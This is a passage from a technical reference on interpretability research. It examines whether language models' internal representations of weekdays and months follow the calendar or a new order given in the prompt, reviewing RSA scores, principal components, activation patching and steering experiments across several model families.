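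The difference strongly affects the days. If the copies keep their full length but lie in entirely separate directions, nothing cancels, and the multiplier for each harmonic becomes √(1 + *w*² cos²(2π*ks*/7)). With steps of three and a weight of 1, the radii of 3, 1.5 and 1 become 4.04, 1.77 and 1.02. The calendar ring grows because the copies form an upside-down calendar ring of their own. This happens because the average of Monday's neighbours, Thursday and Friday, lies opposite Monday on the calendar ring. With steps of two, the new ring stays in the fifth and sixth components.

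Even random vectors would no longer produce a ring in the new order as the leading structure, because the roughest pattern would grow by a factor of 1.35 and the new ring by only 1.18. The toy model works because its copies land in the same directions as the originals. Arditi's observation that activations lie between two centroids suggests that some real copies do too, but he observed this for unrelated words on a grid.

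Arditi's other reservations also apply to the days of the week. The toy model mixes fixed vectors once, whereas the real network transforms the result repeatedly through many heads, MLPs and layers. Barez and colleagues also note that induction becomes more complex in larger models. Arditi studied only the 4×4 grid, where copying pairs is enough to predict the next word.

Arditi also points out that mixing doesn't explain the timing. Previous-token heads are active from the first few words, but the grid becomes clear only after many. Averaging over more occurrences can't fully account for the delay, because he always computed the centroids from the last 200 positions, which hold about as many occurrences of each word after 400 tokens as after 1,400. He suggests that the theory of Yang and colleagues, in which the effect builds up over both the prompt and the layers, may give a fuller explanation.

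Comparing the radius of the calendar ring before and after the examples would help to separate these possibilities. If the model minimises the energy only in the remaining directions, the ring should keep its radius under any shuffle. If the copies land in the same directions as the originals, the ring should shrink, and much more for steps of three than for steps of two. At a weight of ½, it should shrink to 55% of its original radius for steps of three and 89% for steps of two. If the copies land in separate directions, the ring should grow slightly or stay about the same size.

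## When the new order is stated as a rule

Energy minimisation, averaging over neighbours and copying the previous word all concern prompts in which neighbours appear together many times. A rule can give the same order without the repetition. David and Fomin tested such rules in July 2026. In their largest models, the distances between the representations of the days followed the stated order and the calendar order had almost disappeared, which is the reverse of the result in the shuffled-weekday experiment.

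### A redefined calendar

The prompt redefines the calendar and gives the shuffled order either as a numbered list or as one sentence for each consecutive pair, such as "Wednesday is immediately followed by Monday". The list version then repeats the order as a cycle and includes instructions for counting steps along it.

In each prompt, a question about one day follows the rule. David and Fomin used six phrasings, such as "From Monday, advance 2 steps. Which item?", each with one to six steps, for a total of 36 questions per day. They took the activation at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the model's layers, and averaged it over the 36 questions to get the day's centroid. They repeated this for ten random shuffles of each set of words.

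The eight models included four from Google's Gemma-4 family (E2B, E4B, 12B and 31B), three from Alibaba's Qwen-3.5 family (4B, 9B and 27B), and Llama-3.1-8B. The number before each "B" is the model's rough size in billions of parameters. All eight had received extra training to follow instructions.

### Turning distances into a score

David and Fomin used *representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, to measure which order the centroids follow. RSA describes a representation by the distances between its items, then compares these with the distances that a hypothesis predicts (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014, *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*).

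The measured distance between days *i* and *j* is

*D*ᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(*c*ᵢ − *m*, *c*ⱼ − *m*),

where *c*ᵢ is the centroid of day *i* and *m* is the mean of all the centroids. For a ring of *N* words, the predicted distance is the number of steps between two words by the shorter route:

*T*ᵢⱼ = min(|*i* − *j*|, *N* − |*i* − *j*|).

Here *i* and *j* are positions in whichever order is being tested. The RSA score is Spearman's rank correlation between *D* and *T* over all pairs. This is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the two sets of distances, so only the ordering of the distances matters.

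Suppose the prompt states the three-step star (Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday) and the centroids form a perfect ring in this order. The 21 pairs of days then fall into three groups of seven by distance. Pairs in a group share the average of their ranks, which gives the groups ranks of 4, 11 and 18.

| Pairs | Steps in the calendar (rank) | Steps in the stated order (rank) | Measured distance (rank) |
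|---|---|---|---|
| One day apart, such as Monday and Tuesday | 1 (4) | 2 (11) | 1.22 (11) |
| Two days apart, such as Monday and Wednesday | 2 (11) | 3 (18) | 1.90 (18) |
| Three days apart, such as Monday and Thursday | 3 (18) | 1 (4) | 0.38 (4) |

The measured ranks match the stated order exactly, so the stated order scores +1. The calendar ranks deviate from the middle rank of 11 by −7, 0 and 7, and the measured ranks deviate by 0, 7 and −7. The products of these deviations add up to −49. Dividing by 98, the sum of squares of either set, gives the calendar order a score of −0.5.

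The baseline for the calendar score therefore depends on the shuffle. If the new order had completely replaced the calendar order, the score would be −0.5 for either regular star and −0.36 for the irregular order above (Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Tuesday, Friday, Wednesday, Saturday). A score of zero on a star would mean that some of the calendar order had survived. Across all possible shuffles, the baseline averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.27, so the mean over ten random shuffles should usually fall within about 0.08 of zero. These baselines and the other calculations below that use idealised rings and lines are original to this reference.

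### The scores for days and months

These are the scores that David and Fomin report when the model must answer immediately, averaged over ten shuffles.

| Model | Stated order: days | Stated order: months | Calendar order: days | Calendar order: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.87 | +0.81 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-12B | +0.81 | +0.54 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
| Gemma-E4B | +0.72 | +0.58 | +0.06 | +0.31 |
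| Gemma-E2B | +0.60 | +0.59 | −0.06 | +0.23 |
| Qwen-27B | +0.67 | +0.71 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-9B | +0.10 | +0.60 | +0.44 | +0.19 |
| Qwen-4B | +0.31 | +0.46 | +0.24 | +0.38 |

Llama-3.1-8B scored only 0.08 for the stated order. For clock hours, Gemma-31B scored +0.82 for the stated order and −0.05 for the usual one.

Gemma-31B's +0.87 is close to the maximum, because real distances are never exactly equal, and without ties a perfect ordering of the 21 distances scores only 0.94. The model's calendar score of −0.03 is about what we would expect if the calendar had no influence. In the irregular order, adding a calendar ring with half the radius of the new one would raise the calendar score from −0.36 to −0.11, while the stated score would fall only to 0.96. A calendar ring of that size should therefore show up in the average over ten shuffles, unless most of the shuffles happened to have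 low baselines.

David and Fomin conclude that the stated order dominates only in capable models, and that the effect weakens or reverses in smaller ones. The table supports this less clearly than their summary suggests. Within the Gemma family, the score for days rises steadily with size, but even the smallest model follows the stated order and shows no trace of the calendar order. It does much better than Qwen-9B, which kept the calendar order for days but followed the stated order for months. Model family and word set seem to matter as much as size.

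The form of the answer also affects the gap between the two scores. When Gemma-31B could reason before answering, its gap for days, measured before the reasoning began, was 0.58 instead of 0.90.

### What seven points can rule out

A high score would mean little if the same seven centroids fitted any order equally well, so David and Fomin compared two prompts for Gemma-31B, one with the days in their natural order and one with a shuffled order. With the shuffled prompt, the centroids scored +0.84 for the shuffled order and −0.04 for the calendar order. With the natural prompt, the scores were −0.10 and +0.87. The centroids had therefore moved, rather than staying in a fixed arrangement with new labels.

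They also scored the centroids from the shuffled prompt against all 5,040 possible orderings of the days, and the stated order tied for first place. They count 15 tied orderings, but the correct number is probably 14, because each ring corresponds to 14 equivalent orderings and a second tied ring would bring the total to 28.

Another control keeps the centroids and randomly reassigns the day or month names among them, 2,000 times per shuffle. This guards against a known problem, which is that activations all point in nearly the same direction. Before subtracting the mean, the cosine between neighbours was 0.986 in the stated order and 0.979 in the calendar, so the order accounts for very little of the whole activation. For months, no random reassignment in either of the two largest models scored as high as the real labels. For days, up to 0.5% of reassignments did in Gemma-31B and up to 0.8%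 in Qwen-27B.

Seven points can't give a much stronger result. One reassignment in 360 reproduces the same ring, so the *p*-value can't fall below about 0.003, however clear the ring is. Nili and colleagues put the minimum for this test at seven items, but their software requires 20.

They also point out that the test shows whether an order fits better than random labels, but not whether the stated order fits better than the calendar order. The evidence for that is the gap between the two orders' scores and how consistent that gap is across shuffles.

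Using Spearman's correlation could also bias a comparison. Both Nili and colleagues and *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, a later guide to the method, warn that it favours hypotheses that predict many equal distances. This matters when comparing a ring with a line, but not when comparing the two orders, because both orders predict seven pairs at each of three distances.

### A ring or a position in a list?

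The prompt lists the days in the stated order, so the centroids might reflect only each day's place in the list. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) makes this more plausible. Zhou gave models short lists of facts, such as "Alice eats the apple. Bob eats the pear", followed by a question about one of them. At the last token, the activation depended mainly on whether the question concerned the first fact, the second or a later one. In Llama-3.1-8B, the fact's position explained 49% of the variation between questions about the same list, and the person named in the question explained none of it. In longer lists, the positions formed a chain, with the later ones closer together.

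A question about the third day in a list could likewise produce a "third item" activation, whichever day it was. The centroids would then lie along a line in the stated order. Seven evenly spaced points on a line would score +0.62 against the ring, so a fairly high score doesn't show that the centroids form a ring.

In a ring, the last day is close to the first. David and Fomin divided the distance between these two days by the typical distance between neighbouring days. In Gemma-31B, the ratio was 2.09 when the prompt gave only the list and 1.09 when it also stated that the last day leads back to the first. When the prompt mentioned the two days together without stating any relation, the ratio was 2.19. List position therefore can't fully explain Gemma-31B's arrangement.

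The evidence for Qwen-27B is weaker. Its ratio fell only from 1.96 to 1.36, and a line still fitted its centroids slightly better than a ring, even though the tied distances favour the ring. Its score of +0.67 for the days is not far above what a line would give.

### Trees and grids

Because reordering a ring can't turn it into a tree, David and Fomin declared a hierarchy of the same seven days, with one day at the top, two below it and four below those. They then tested whether days at the same level had similar centroids. The scores for level were +0.67 in Gemma-31B and +0.68 in Qwen-27B, and the centroids no longer formed a ring.

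The number of dimensions in use, measured as (Σλ)²/Σλ² where the λ are the variances of the components, also changed. For Gemma-31B, it was 4.0 when a ring was stated in the prompt and 1.8 when a tree was. A single perfect circle would give 2, but a ring with the harmonics from the earlier exponential example would give 4.7, so a value of 4.0 alone is not evidence of a hidden second order.

In a seven-day tree, each level has a different role. The top day is a parent but not a child, the middle two are both, and the bottom four are children but not parents. The centroids might reflect these roles rather than the hierarchy as a whole. A larger tree of 31 unrelated nouns is a better test because the words in its three middle levels all have the same role. Its scores for level were +0.73 and +0.63.

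Shuffling the parent-child statements barely changed the scores for level, which counts against order of mention as the explanation for trees. But parents and their children were the pairs furthest apart, whereas in the maps that form in graph tracing, linked words end up close together. David and Fomin don't present the arrangement as a faithful map of the tree.

They also tested a two-dimensional layout learned in pretraining. For the nine letters in the left-hand block of a QWERTY keyboard (Q, W, E, A, S, D, Z, X, C), Qwen-27B's activations moderately resembled the physical layout, with a score of +0.53. When the prompt declared a different 3×3 layout, the new layout scored +0.78 and the keyboard layout +0.09. In Gemma-31B, where the keyboard layout was weak to begin with, the scores were +0.42 and +0.02.

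### The day word keeps the calendar order

All these results come from activations at the end of the prompt. David and Fomin followed Gemma-31B's activations from the day word in the question to the end of the sentence. At the day word, the activations still had the calendar order, and the stated order appeared by the last token.

The day word in the question comes after the rule, so attention could have carried information about the new order to that position. Evidently it didn't carry enough to displace the calendar order there. Both orders were therefore present in the same run of the model, at different positions, and the rule overwrote the calendar order only at the last token.

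We would expect this from neighbour mixing. In a question like "From Monday, advance 2 steps", the word before the day is "From" for every day, so copying that word into the day's representation leaves the calendar ring intact. The order at the end of the prompt must then come from another source, such as attention heads that look up the day in the list.

The calendar order is also weaker at the end of a prompt, because the weekday ring is much smaller after the day word. When Gupta and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B arithmetic questions about the days, they could identify the day perfectly at the day word from layer 2 onwards. At the position where the model answers, they did no better than chance at layer 2 and passed 80% only at layer 18. A stated order that dominates at the last token may therefore have had little calendar order to displace.

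This objection has limits. RSA ignores the size of a ring, so even a faint calendar ring could have scored highly, and Gemma-31B's last token did score +0.87 for the calendar when the prompt gave the natural order. Measuring the calendar score at the last token with no rule in the prompt would settle the matter. David and Fomin give a baseline for days without a rule in their comparison of rings and trees, but it comes from the day word, not the last token.

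### Why the two experiments differ

The two experiments differ in nearly every respect that could affect the outcome.

| | Park and colleagues | David and Fomin |
|---|---|---|
| New order | Shown through pairs of neighbours | Stated as a rule |
| Models tested on the days | Llama-3.1-8B | Eight, up to 31B |
| Readout position | The day words | The last token of the prompt |
| Averaging | Recent occurrences of each day in seven prompts | 36 questions about each day |
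| Measure | Rank of the principal components | RSA |
| Shuffles shown | One | Ten per set of words |

The evidence is clearest for readout position, because in Gemma-31B the position changed while the model, the rule and the measure stayed the same. At the day word, the calendar order is stronger in both experiments.

The two results may differ for a reason beyond the choice of token. In graph tracing, the model predicts the next word from the position of each day word, so the activation there has to both represent the current day and prepare the prediction. This could explain why Park and colleagues found both rings there. A question separates these two functions, and the two orders then appear at different tokens. This is only a conjecture, but it would make the two results much less contradictory.

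Model size also varied within a single experiment, but its effect is hard to isolate because the model families differed too. The most useful comparison is Llama-3.1-8B, the only model both teams tested on the days. The stated order did not dominate there either, scoring 0.08, so stating a rule is not enough to make a new order dominate. The comparison is imperfect because Park and colleagues used the version without instruction training. However, that training isn't strictly necessary, since Gemma-31B without it scored +0.62 for a stated order of the months.

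**Rule or examples** is the difference that David and Fomin mention first when they explain why their result differs, along with the readout position. Nobody has isolated it for the days. Two studies of other tasks suggest that it could matter:

- Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, gave models tasks such as naming a country's capital, either through examples or through an instruction. For each form of prompt, they picked out the 20 attention heads whose outputs did most to produce the right answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, only four heads were in both sets.
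- Lepori and colleagues found that models with up to 27 billion parameters solved puzzles about a grid of unrelated words far more often when the prompt listed each word's coordinates than when they had to infer the grid from a walk. On a 4×4 grid, accuracy was about 40% with the walk, whereas some models exceeded 75% with the coordinates.

Neither study measured which of two competing orders was stronger in the activations. Their results make it plausible that a rule and a set of examples work through different mechanisms, but not that a rule produces a stronger ring.

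Averaging probably determines whether the new order is visible. In the 31-word tree, the wording of the question accounted for 97% of the variation in position at the last token. Each word went through the same set of questions, so averaging removed this variation and left the arrangement of the words. PCA on the individual activations would mostly have shown differences between questions. Averaging has a different effect in graph tracing, because each day has different words before it, and those differences help produce the new ring. No experiment has applied both kinds of averaging to the same prompts.

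**The measure** can be checked by calculation. Take the earlier model of two perfect rings in separate directions, with the three-step star as the new order. RSA depends on the total distance between days, so it gives these scores:

| Radius of the new ring, relative to the calendar ring | Score for the new order | Score for the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.67 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Between 0.67 and 1.34 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
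| More than 1.34 | +1 | −0.5 |

If the calendar ring in the shuffled-weekday experiment was twice as large as the new one, RSA would have given the new order a score of −0.5 despite a perfect new ring in the third and fourth components. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B's score of 0.08 doesn't rule out a weaker ring in the stated order.

But the measure doesn't explain the result in the large models. David and Fomin recomputed the scores for one shuffle of the days using only the leading principal components.

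| Model | First two components | First three | All | Variance in the first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | +0.81 | +0.85 | +0.82 | 88% |
| Qwen-27B | +0.78 | +0.71 | +0.65 | 83% |
| Gemma-E2B | +0.55 | +0.64 | +0.56 | 71% |
| Qwen-9B | +0.28 | +0.23 | +0.26 | 71% |
| Qwen-4B | +0.32 | +0.31 | +0.24 | 63% |

The scores broadly agree, so in the two largest models the stated order occupies the leading components, where Park and colleagues found the calendar order. A plot of the first two components would have led to the same conclusion as RSA.

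The calendar could still form a ring in the lower components, the reverse of the earlier result. In Gemma-31B, that ring would have to be fairly small. Components four to six together account for 12% of the variance, and a round ring has equal variance in both of its components, so a ring in the third and fourth could account for at most 24%. The published scores don't include a calendar score for the lower components alone.

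A direct comparison would need to give one large model two prompts, a rule and a long series of pairs, and apply both measures at both readout positions for each prompt. The prompt with pairs could end with a question about one of the days, so that the day word and the last token are separate in both prompts.

### Building a new shape or reconfiguring the old one

David and Fomin leave open how the new arrangement arises. For words with no familiar order, they argue, the model must build it from the rule because it has no stored order to retrieve. For the days, the model could build a new ring in the same way, or it could rearrange the days on the stored calendar ring. Both processes would produce the same distances, so their measurements can't show which one occurred.

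The days keep their calendar order at the day word, so the model doesn't rearrange the original ring everywhere. It could still rearrange a copy as the information moves to the end of the prompt. If so, the stated order at the last token should lie in the same plane as the calendar order does there when the prompt gives the natural order. A different plane would suggest that the model built a new ring. RSA gives the same score in both cases because it compares only distances.

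## Whether the model's answers depend on the new order

The ring affects the model's answers only if later parts of the model use it, whether the model builds a new ring or rearranges a copy of the old one. Reading the new order from the activations doesn't show that those parts use it. Even if the order affects the next word the model predicts, the model may be unable to use it for anything else, such as answering a question or applying a new rule.

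Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* in a given context if it plays a causal role in the model's response there, and *flexibly deployable* if it also does so in contexts other than the one that produced it. Most of the evidence on these two stronger claims comes from words with no familiar order.

### Moving a word to another place on the ring

Park and colleagues tested whether the leading principal components affect the model's next prediction by editing them. If a prompt ended in "apple", for example, they changed that word's activation so that its coordinates on the first two components matched the average coordinates of a target word, such as "sand", and left the rest of the activation alone. If later layers use those coordinates, the model should now predict a neighbour of "sand". They did this for 1,000 prompts and every possible target word. The table shows how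 often the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the target.

| Edit | Ring | Square grid | Hexagonal grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two components | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Three components | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |

The coordinates affect the prediction. A flat ring needs only two dimensions, so the gain from the third component suggests that the model also uses something the usual plot does not show. Park and colleagues describe the test as rudimentary and conclude that the components have "some" causal role but do not fully explain the predictions.

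The 20% baseline on the ring is higher than expected. Some targets share a neighbour with the original word, so the baseline shouldn't be zero. But on a ring of ten words, the size in the main experiment, a model that always predicted a neighbour of the original word would score only 11%, while guessing evenly among the ten words would score 20%. Park and colleagues don't give the ring's size or the prompt length for this test, so it's unclear whether the ring was smaller or the model wasn't yet following it reliably.

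A more basic uncertainty is how the later layers use the coordinates. Each word has its own place in the plane, so the coordinates also identify the word. A later layer could use them to identify the edited activation as "sand" and copy whatever followed "sand" earlier in the prompt. In that case, the distances between the words would not affect the prediction.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on a 5×5 grid and a 9×9 cylinder. They fitted a smooth surface through the centroids of the words' activations, then gradually moved the last word's activation across it. The predictions shifted smoothly from one grid position to the next, and movement along one axis of the grid barely affected the other. When the researchers moved the activation in a straight line instead,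 the predictions jumped from the starting position to the end.

This is better evidence that the layout matters, but it isn't conclusive. A path along the surface passes through or near the centroids of the words in between, so if a model only recognised the nearest word, its answers would still go through the same words in the same order, although they would change more abruptly.

### Removing the directions that contain the grid

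jackransome removed the directions instead of editing them. He ran ten random walks on the same 4×4 grid of words, took the two leading components from each run, and combined them into a three-dimensional subspace that captured 93.3% of their variation. He then deleted this subspace from the activations in ten new prompts of 1,500 tokens. The average probability on valid neighbours fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Deleting a random three-dimensional subspace left it at 89.7%.

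Guessing would score 18.8%, so the deletion removed a little over a quarter of the model's advantage over chance. To explain the remaining advantage, jackransome suggests that the grid may extend into dimensions he didn't remove, or that the model may have similar representations in other subspaces.

The random subspace is a weak control. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain on average less than 0.1% of an activation's squared length, so deleting them should have almost no effect on predictions. The grid's directions are among those along which the words differ most, and deleting them could harm predictions simply by making the words harder to tell apart. Three directions with equally high variance but no connection to the grid would be a stricter control.

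He also combined the deletion with the head ablations from *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. With 32 copying heads switched off, the score was 28%, and also deleting the subspace lowered it to 20%. He concludes that the geometry is part of how these heads contribute to the predictions, not just a by-product. That is plausible, but 28% is already so close to chance that the further drop is weak evidence of how the two effects combine.

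Kowalyshyn and colleagues ran the closest causal test of two competing orders, although both orders came from the prompt. Replacing activations in late layers almost fully transferred the model's preference for one graph over the other. This would probably happen under any mechanism, because activations near the output already contain much of the prediction. Their steering result is more informative, because adding a vector for the difference between the two graphs moved the predictions in the intended direction, while other vectors of the same length and vectors computed from shuffled labels did not.

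None of these experiments used days in a conflicting order, which could give quite different results. In the shuffled-weekday experiment, each day has its own place on each ring, so either ring identifies the day. The model could use the calendar ring to identify the current word as "Monday", and then copy Monday's new neighbours from the prompt. Its answers would follow the new order, as they did in that experiment, but they would depend on the calendar ring.

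Researchers could test whether the model's answers depend on the new order by editing its representations so that the two rings disagree. They would leave Monday's coordinates on the calendar ring unchanged and move its coordinates in the third and fourth components, which contain the new ring, to Tuesday's. If the model then predicts Tuesday's neighbours in the new order, it uses the new ring to identify the day, but if it still predicts Monday's, the new ring may have no effect on its answers.

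### Using the order after a delay

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use an in-context order outside the walk they learned it from. They used four open instruction-tuned models: Google's Gemma 3 at 4B, 12B and 27B, and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-13B. The layouts were lines of 16 or 25 words and 4×4 or 5×5 grids. For each model and layout, they chose the prompt length at which the representations best matched the layout, and tested 1,000 assignments of words to positions.

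The first experiment changed only where the walk appeared in the conversation. In one condition, the walk began the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message and the model had to give the next word in its reply, so a few formatting tokens and the start of the answer came between the last word of the walk and the prediction.

The models reliably predicted a valid word when they continued the walk, but did poorly after the delay. By both of Lepori and colleagues' measures, the models' representations fitted the layout about equally well in the two conditions, and any small difference favoured the delayed one. Longer prompts of 1,500 words or pairs didn't help.

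We would expect this if the models rely on induction heads, because these match on the current word. When the model continues a walk that ends in "apple", the current word is "apple". After the delay, the current token is a formatting token or part of the answer, so the model has to retrieve "apple" from the end of the walk before looking for its neighbours. Lepori and colleagues didn't test this, but it would explain why predictions are good in one condition and poor in the other even though the geometry is the same in both.

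### Applying a new rule to the order

The second experiment, called *adaptive world modeling*, requires more than predicting a neighbouring word. After the walk, the prompt gives examples of a rule that maps each word to another at a fixed offset, such as two places further down the grid. The model then has to apply the rule to a word that wasn't in the examples. The words are arbitrary, so the model can infer the rule only from their places in the layout.

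The open models did poorly. Their best results were around 40%, on the 4×4 grid, for rules of one and two steps. A shortcut for the one-step rule is to guess any word that appeared next to the query word in the walk. Lepori and colleagues calculate that this guess would score 33.3% on the 4×4 grid and 53.3% on the line of 16 words.

The two-step rule on the small grid also has a shortcut, which the paper doesn't mention. Only eight of the 16 words have another word two places below them, and the prompt shows six of these eight pairs, which use up 12 words. That leaves the query word and three others, one of which is the answer. Guessing among those three would score 33% without any knowledge of the grid, so a score of 40% is weak evidence that the models used the grid at all.

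The models could often learn the rule, since they did much better when the prompt listed every word's coordinates. They had trouble applying the layout they had inferred from the walk. Lepori and colleagues also found that representations of the same words fitted the grid less well in the examples of the rule than in the walk.

Neighbour mixing predicts such a decline, because the word before "apple" in the examples usually isn't one of its neighbours. The arrangement would then reflect recent text rather than provide a map the model could use later.

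Lepori and colleagues gave the same task to four reasoning models released in 2025: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The walks had 1,500 words, or 1,500 pairs for the lines. Several of the reasoning models did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids.

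Follow-up tests on the two Gemini models help to locate the difficulty:

- With the coordinates stated in the prompt, both models solved the task almost perfectly.
- Asked to describe the structure behind a walk, both did fairly well. However, the grading was lenient: an answer counted as correct if it mentioned a grid of the right size, even if it put the words in the wrong places.
- With the size of the grid and the nature of the rule given as hints, they improved but still made errors.
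- With little or no reasoning allowed, Pro usually got worse, while Flash sometimes got much better.

The newer versions of these models may well do better. The tested models' internal activations aren't public, so nobody can check whether they formed a clear grid but failed to use it, or never formed one. The evidence for inert representations therefore comes from the four open models, and all of it involves orders shown through examples. A stated order may be easier to use because the model can look it up in the prompt.

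### Swapping one day for another

David and Fomin used activation patching to test stated orders of the days. Suppose the prompt states the three-step star (Monday, Thursday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Tuesday, Friday) and asks which day is one step after Monday, so the correct answer is Thursday. In one layer, they replaced the activation at the word "Monday" with the activation of another day, taken from a prompt with the same rule. If that other day is Tuesday, a model that uses the patched activation should answer Friday, which follows Tuesday in the stated order. In a prompt that states the normal calendar, the same swap should produce Wednesday.

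Across all 42 ordered pairs of days and two shuffles, Gemma-31B always gave the donor's successor in the stated order. When the prompt gave the natural order, it gave the donor's successor in calendar order. In both cases, the donor's successor in the other order appeared at about the chance rate of one in seven.

Two controls make a trivial explanation unlikely. A random vector of the same length as the donor's activation produced the expected answer only at the chance rate, so disturbing the activation isn't enough to produce that answer. The second control placed the donor's activation one token away from the day word. This still changed the answer in early layers but no longer did by 45% of the way through the network, so by then the model was using the day's activation only at the day word's position.

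The table shows the share of answers that were the donor's successor in the order given in the prompt. David and Fomin report each score at the layer where it was highest.

| Model | Shuffled order in the prompt | Natural order in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-E2B | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-E4B | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-12B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-31B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-4B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
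| Qwen-27B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the three largest models scored high in both columns and passed the position control. In the smaller models, the swap worked only in early layers, where it differs little from changing the word in the prompt. David and Fomin don't explain why the smallest Gemma model never gave the donor's successor under the natural order.

### Reading the day is not the same as using the ring

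David and Fomin conclude that the model uses the map set by the context and that this map is "a computation, not a lookup". A fixed table of successors in the model's parameters would indeed give the same answer under both prompts. But the model could look up the answer in the prompt. The rule may contain the sentence "Tuesday is immediately followed by Friday", or a list in which Friday comes right after Tuesday, so the model only has to find Tuesday and copy the day that follows it in the text.

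The swap shows that the activation at the day word determines which day the model answers about. It has much the same effect as editing the question to say "Tuesday" instead of "Monday". Any method of answering that starts from the day in the question would pass this test, whether it rotates a point on a ring, searches a list or adds numbers. David and Fomin acknowledge part of this limitation, writing that the patch doesn't identify which geometric direction carries the day's identity. They leave an intervention on the ring itself to future work.

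The swap replaced the activation at the day word, where Gemma-31B's activations were still arranged in calendar order, although this was measured in a later layer. The ring in the stated order appeared at the last token of the prompt, and no experiment edited it there. The swapped-in activation may therefore have been a point on the calendar ring, even though it led the model to the correct neighbour in the stated order.

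The test would be more precise if the donor activation came from a prompt without any rule. The donor prompt had the same rule, so its activation could already have contained information about the day's new neighbours. If a "Tuesday" activation from a prompt without a rule also produced Friday, the activation would need to supply only the day, and the order would come from the rest of the prompt.

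Comparing the swaps with the distance scores gives another reason for doubt. Qwen-9B's activations at the end of the prompt followed the calendar more closely than the stated order. Yet after a swap, the model gave the donor's successor in the stated order 89% of the time. It seems to have answered these one-step questions from the new order even though its activations showed little sign of a new ring.

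Across all eight models, a better fit to the stated order goes with more accurate one-step answers (rank correlation 0.83). But larger models tend to be better at both, and David and Fomin note that the correlation isn't independent of scale.

### Questions that need several steps

To answer a one-step question, the model only needs to know a day's neighbour, so a question such as "what is four steps after Monday?" better tests whether it can use the whole order. If the model worked by rotating a point on a ring of seven days, four steps would be a larger turn than one, but not necessarily harder.

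David and Fomin asked questions with one to six steps and compared two ways of answering.

| Model | Immediate answer | Answer after scripted steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-31B | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.44 | 0.99 |

Both models answered every one-step question correctly without reasoning. On questions with two to six steps, accuracy must have averaged about 0.48 for Gemma-31B and 0.33 for Qwen-27B, if each number of steps counts equally. Chance is 0.14. Under the normal calendar, both models' accuracy stayed near the maximum for any number of steps, so the difficulty was specific to the new order.

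With scripted steps, the model was prompted to work through the order one day at a time. This turns a four-step question into four one-step questions, and the model can answer each by finding the current day in the rule and copying the next. The perfect scores show that the model can follow the stated order reliably, but it doesn't need a ring to do so.

When the models could use any method of reasoning, Gemma-31B again scored 1.00 and Qwen-27B scored 0.89. Qwen's nine errors out of 84 were all unfinished answers, which reached the length limit while the model was still working out whether positions in the order started at 0 or 1. The prompt was ambiguous on this point because it numbered the list from 1 but called the starting day position 0.

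In Gemma-31B, the ring was present for every number of steps, including those for which the immediate answers were often wrong, so a clear ring at the end of the prompt is not enough for a correct answer. The Qwen-9B results suggest that it may not be necessary for a one-step answer either. The ring could still contribute in larger models, for example by making the right neighbour stand out more, but these results can be explained without it doing so.

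The number of steps affects the answer. When David and Fomin swapped the activation of the number in the question for that of another number, Gemma-12B and Gemma-31B always gave the answer for the new number, and Qwen-27B did so 96% of the time. But they included only pairs of numbers for which the model had answered correctly before the swap, so these scores don't conflict with the poor results on multi-step questions.

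### A ring can hold an answer without computing it

Researchers have examined the role of the familiar calendar ring in more detail, which makes it a useful comparison. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about days by ordinary addition, and they traced the calculation through the last token of the prompt. They looked for small sets of directions that carried the starting day, the number of days to add, or the answer, and swapped the contents of these directions between prompts.

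Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting day or the number changed the answer as expected in more than 95% of cases. Just after it, these swaps no longer did so reliably, but swapping the answer did. The addition therefore happens in that MLP, before the weekday circle appears. On ordinary sums, switching off the 28 neurons responsible for addition reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%.

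But moving an activation along the calendar ring does change the model's answer. The weekday experiment in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* moved activations in layer 28 of the same model from one day to another through 50 intermediate points. The most likely answer passed through the days in order when the path followed the ring, but skipped days when the path was a straight line. The output probabilities deviated from those the model normally produces by a total of 0.34 along the ring and 0.93 along the straight line.

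The two results are compatible because the steering happened ten layers after the addition. The ring in layer 28 also represented answers, since each of its points was an average over questions with the same correct answer, such as "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday". Moving along it changes a result that the model has already calculated. A ring can therefore have a strong causal effect on the output without helping to calculate the answer.

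The same may be true of the ring in a stated order. David and Fomin measured it three quarters of the way through each model, which is about where the circle of answers appears in Llama-3.1-8B (layers 22 to 25 of 32). But they also found the stated order when the prompt only mentioned a day or told a short story about it, with no question to answer, so the ring is unlikely to consist only of prepared answers.

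If a large model also used addition for a stated order, it would need to give the days new numbers, because the usual ones put Thursday three places after Monday but the star puts it one place after. The numbered list in David and Fomin's prompt supplies such numbers, so a model could add the steps to a day's place in the list and look up the result. Feucht and colleagues found that most of Llama's errors on ordinary calendar questions came when the answer went past the end of the cycle. If the errors on shuffled orders also clustered at the end of the list, that would point to addition rather than rotation.

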